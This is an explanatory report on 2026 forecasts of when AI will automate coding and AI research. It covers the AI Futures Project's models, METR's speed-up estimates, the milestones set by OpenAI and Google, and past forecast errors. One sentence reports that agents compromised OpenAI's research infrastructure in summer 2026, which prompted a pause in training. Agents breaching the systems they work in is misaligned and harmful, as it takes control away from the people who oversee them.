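In the group's model, AI automates coding first and research taste second, and AI research then speeds up as AI improves AI. Because these stages are abilities of general models, the forecasts give little guidance on whether agents in chemistry or biology need tools such as AlphaFold.

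### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model measures progress in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new method lets a company train an equally good AI model with half the compute, effective compute doubles. The forecasters must then estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and by August 2026 they had three ways to do this.

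The original method used METR's time horizons. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, estimated that an Automated Coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person a year. At about that time, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) gave the best model's 80% horizon as 70 minutes. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that leaves 10.7 doublings, which would take until autumn 2029 at four months each. Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028, so he expected horizons to grow faster than a steady exponential. They might, because someone who can manage a one-year project may not find a two-year one much harder. But forecasters disagree strongly about this, and it is unclear whether any particular horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

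The group now prefers a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track the extra speed, which is uplift minus 1, and assume that it doubles at a constant rate. If uplift is now *u*, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, and the extra speed doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

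*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimates as an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. The table shows how this result changes if one estimate changes and the others stay the same.

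| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The date depends much more on how useful AI is today than on the exact threshold, and today's uplift is hard to measure. The 1.04 comes from METR's trial with software developers, which probably underestimated the effect. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimate rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the 1.25 is a median for people selected as heavy users of Claude Code, and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey, so they aren't strictly comparable. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference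 to researchers who think the growth is slower.

The remaining method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. This method is the least direct because revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company reserves for customers.

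All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is only weak evidence, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased. Eli Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his estimates for it.

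### How the dates moved during 2026

The table shows each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder, meaning the date by which he gives it a 50% chance of arriving.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | No forecast |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

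*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the large change in April. New models had longer time horizons than expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

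There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. He had moved the model's forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the model behind *AI 2027*, moving its date from 2028 to 2030, and now thinks he was right to do so.

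In November the group moved its dates earlier again, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

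### From a faster pace to a date

The November forecast starts from METR's estimates that Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times its old pace and that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. Adding AI's share of the increase, 0.72, to the old pace of 1 gives a speed-up of about 1.7. The earlier figure of 1.6 is lower because its baseline is the pace Anthropic would have today without AI, not the old pace.

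Both numbers are uncertain, and the result changes a good deal across METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

| Overall pace | If AI causes 50% of the extra | If AI causes 80% of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Lifland and colleagues turned the 1.7 into dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
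|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

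The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the most suspicion. The group ran its existing model with many different settings and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%, so the February date comes from runs that had been very unlikely under the model. When the group also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. The group looked for the reason its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors.

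The arrival date depends on how much progress is still needed as well as how fast it happens. The November forecast came a little under 14 months before the end of 2027. At 1.9 times the old pace, those months would bring as much progress as about 26 months at the old pace. If a Superhuman AI Researcher was two years away at the old pace, it would arrive in late 2027 without further acceleration. If it was four years away, it would arrive around December 2028, and only further acceleration could bring it into 2027.

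### What a date in 2027 depends on

The remaining distance depends heavily on research taste. In a typical run that the group kept, AI already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. TasteVal gives this some support, since Claude Opus 5.5 beat experts at designing experiments on a given problem. The shadow evaluations are evidence against it, because agents given an open question dropped good ideas after poor tests. If METR's index mostly measures skill on given problems, extrapolating it will underestimate the remaining distance.

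The forecast also requires AI to be the main cause of the acceleration, because it depends on better AI continuing to speed up research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more of this compute when they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

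Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers close to seven times as fast, which is roughly the speed-up he needed to explain METR's result through labour alone. On his assumptions, a company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep using frontier AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But the survey compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that also helps with research, so the speed-up over having no AI must be larger.

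A shortage of compute for experiments could also hold back progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck, since extra labour has already helped a lot. He always found a later bottleneck more plausible, and one could still appear. He has moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting runaway progress once it does.

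Finally, the forecast assumes that companies and governments don't deliberately slow down. OpenAI briefly did in the summer of 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model further, and the computing power for that class of model fell by another 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power Astra had lost, so limits on a single model may slow a company's research much less than they slow that model.

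In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The newsletter Natural 20 reports a slower forecast from a METR model, in which AI can automate 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

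### Forecasts with other end points

In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he bases the forecast on public evidence. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two, and expects frontier models to take longer because they are expensive and need many skilled people.

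Clark's main argument, like Anthropic's, is that AI research is mostly engineering and only occasionally needs a radical idea. AI's scores on engineering tests have risen quickly. On CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. AI is weaker at preparing small language models for use, where the best agents scored 25–28% and human teams 51%. He thinks even uncreative AI could improve itself, but more slowly.

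Clark counted AI's lack of striking new ideas as weak evidence against a fast transition. In one of his examples, AI attempted about 700 of Erdős's problems, and the mathematicians involved considered only one of its 13 solutions interesting. The proofs of autumn 2026 have largely removed that objection for mathematics, though not for AI research.

His end point could arrive before or after a Superhuman AI Researcher. A mediocre but fully independent system might build a successor while the best human team could still do better. Or AI might outperform human researchers overall but still need a person for one or two steps.

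OpenAI has set goals with less demanding definitions. In autumn 2025 it announced that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal, defining an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept the March 2028 date for the automated researcher, which it defines as working under human supervision.

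OpenAI's data suggest that its intern needs a fair amount of direction. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for every human working day in its research organisation, but very little of their output was high-level planning. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a 43% chance that the announcement meets a stricter definition that requires an "autonomous" system. OpenAI reported in November that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

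Google's milestone is more formal. The company publishes one threshold for AI that can greatly accelerate machine learning research and another for AI that can automate it, and its Gemini 4 Argon model had reached neither. FutureSearch gives about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one by the end of 2027. Chan and colleagues note that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away".

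The best-known date for science as a whole is much later. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed, aims for AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries largely on its own by 2050. This date is a target, so it doesn't show how likely Kitano thinks success is. The challenge also covers laboratory science, where slow experiments would still limit progress. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 could therefore make the challenge much easier but bring its date forward by fewer years than one might expect. Dated forecasts are scarcer for laboratory science than for AI research, partly because laboratory science has no common measure like time horizons that forecasters could extend.

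### Did engineering come before ideas?

Researchers have for some time expected AI to automate coding before judgement. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports Epoch AI's interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. All eight expected automation over the following five years to focus on work such as coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed much more about the pace. The two most optimistic expected agents to turn plain-English descriptions into working experiments within five years. One of the others called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

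The predicted order has been fairly accurate. In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers used agents mostly for code. By August they were also using them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs, which Owen had listed among the easier tasks, but their use for planning had barely increased. The ZGCM-1 team rated its AI in roughly the same order. Agents were running experiments from written instructions about two years after the interviews, sooner than even the optimists expected.

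But the division between engineering and ideas was too simple. Owen's interviewees considered the analysis of results hard to automate, yet some models in TasteVal beat experts even though they had to interpret their own experiments. Some engineering has also proved difficult. In OpenAI's November data, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks that involved writing the code that runs trained models. How easy a task is to specify and check may predict automation better than whether it is called engineering or research.

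### How accurate have past forecasts been?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts, including his own.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
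| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

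These misses are good evidence against dismissing early dates just because they sound extreme. They are weaker evidence for any particular date, because most of them have the same cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters wrongly expected it to slow down again. Someone who had predicted that one trend correctly would have done well on nearly every question in the table. Forecasters were right that AI's economic effects would come more slowly, with no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

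Optimists have made mistakes too. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged this unlikely. METR's October 2026 findings on AI's limited ability to improve training on its own support that judgement. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. If progress from November 2026 ran at 70–90% of the pace assumed in a forecast for the end of 2027, the date would slip to between February and June 2028. Under Todd's rule for company leaders, OpenAI's March 2028 goal could slip to as late as March 2031.

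The scores in Todd's table also measure something different from ordinary research work. Naam puts the 80% time horizon for work inside OpenAI at about 12 minutes, compared with nearly 27 hours on his extension of METR's measure. If an Automated Coder needed a one-year horizon on that kind of work, it would be 13.3 doublings away and would arrive in early 2031 if the horizon doubled every four months. This is probably too pessimistic, because Kokotajlo chose the one-year requirement for METR's tidier tasks, and some of OpenAI employees' requests may be impossible for anyone. But with an 80% horizon of minutes, AI seems unlikely to replace a whole research staff within a year unless its performance on everyday work improves much faster than it has so far.
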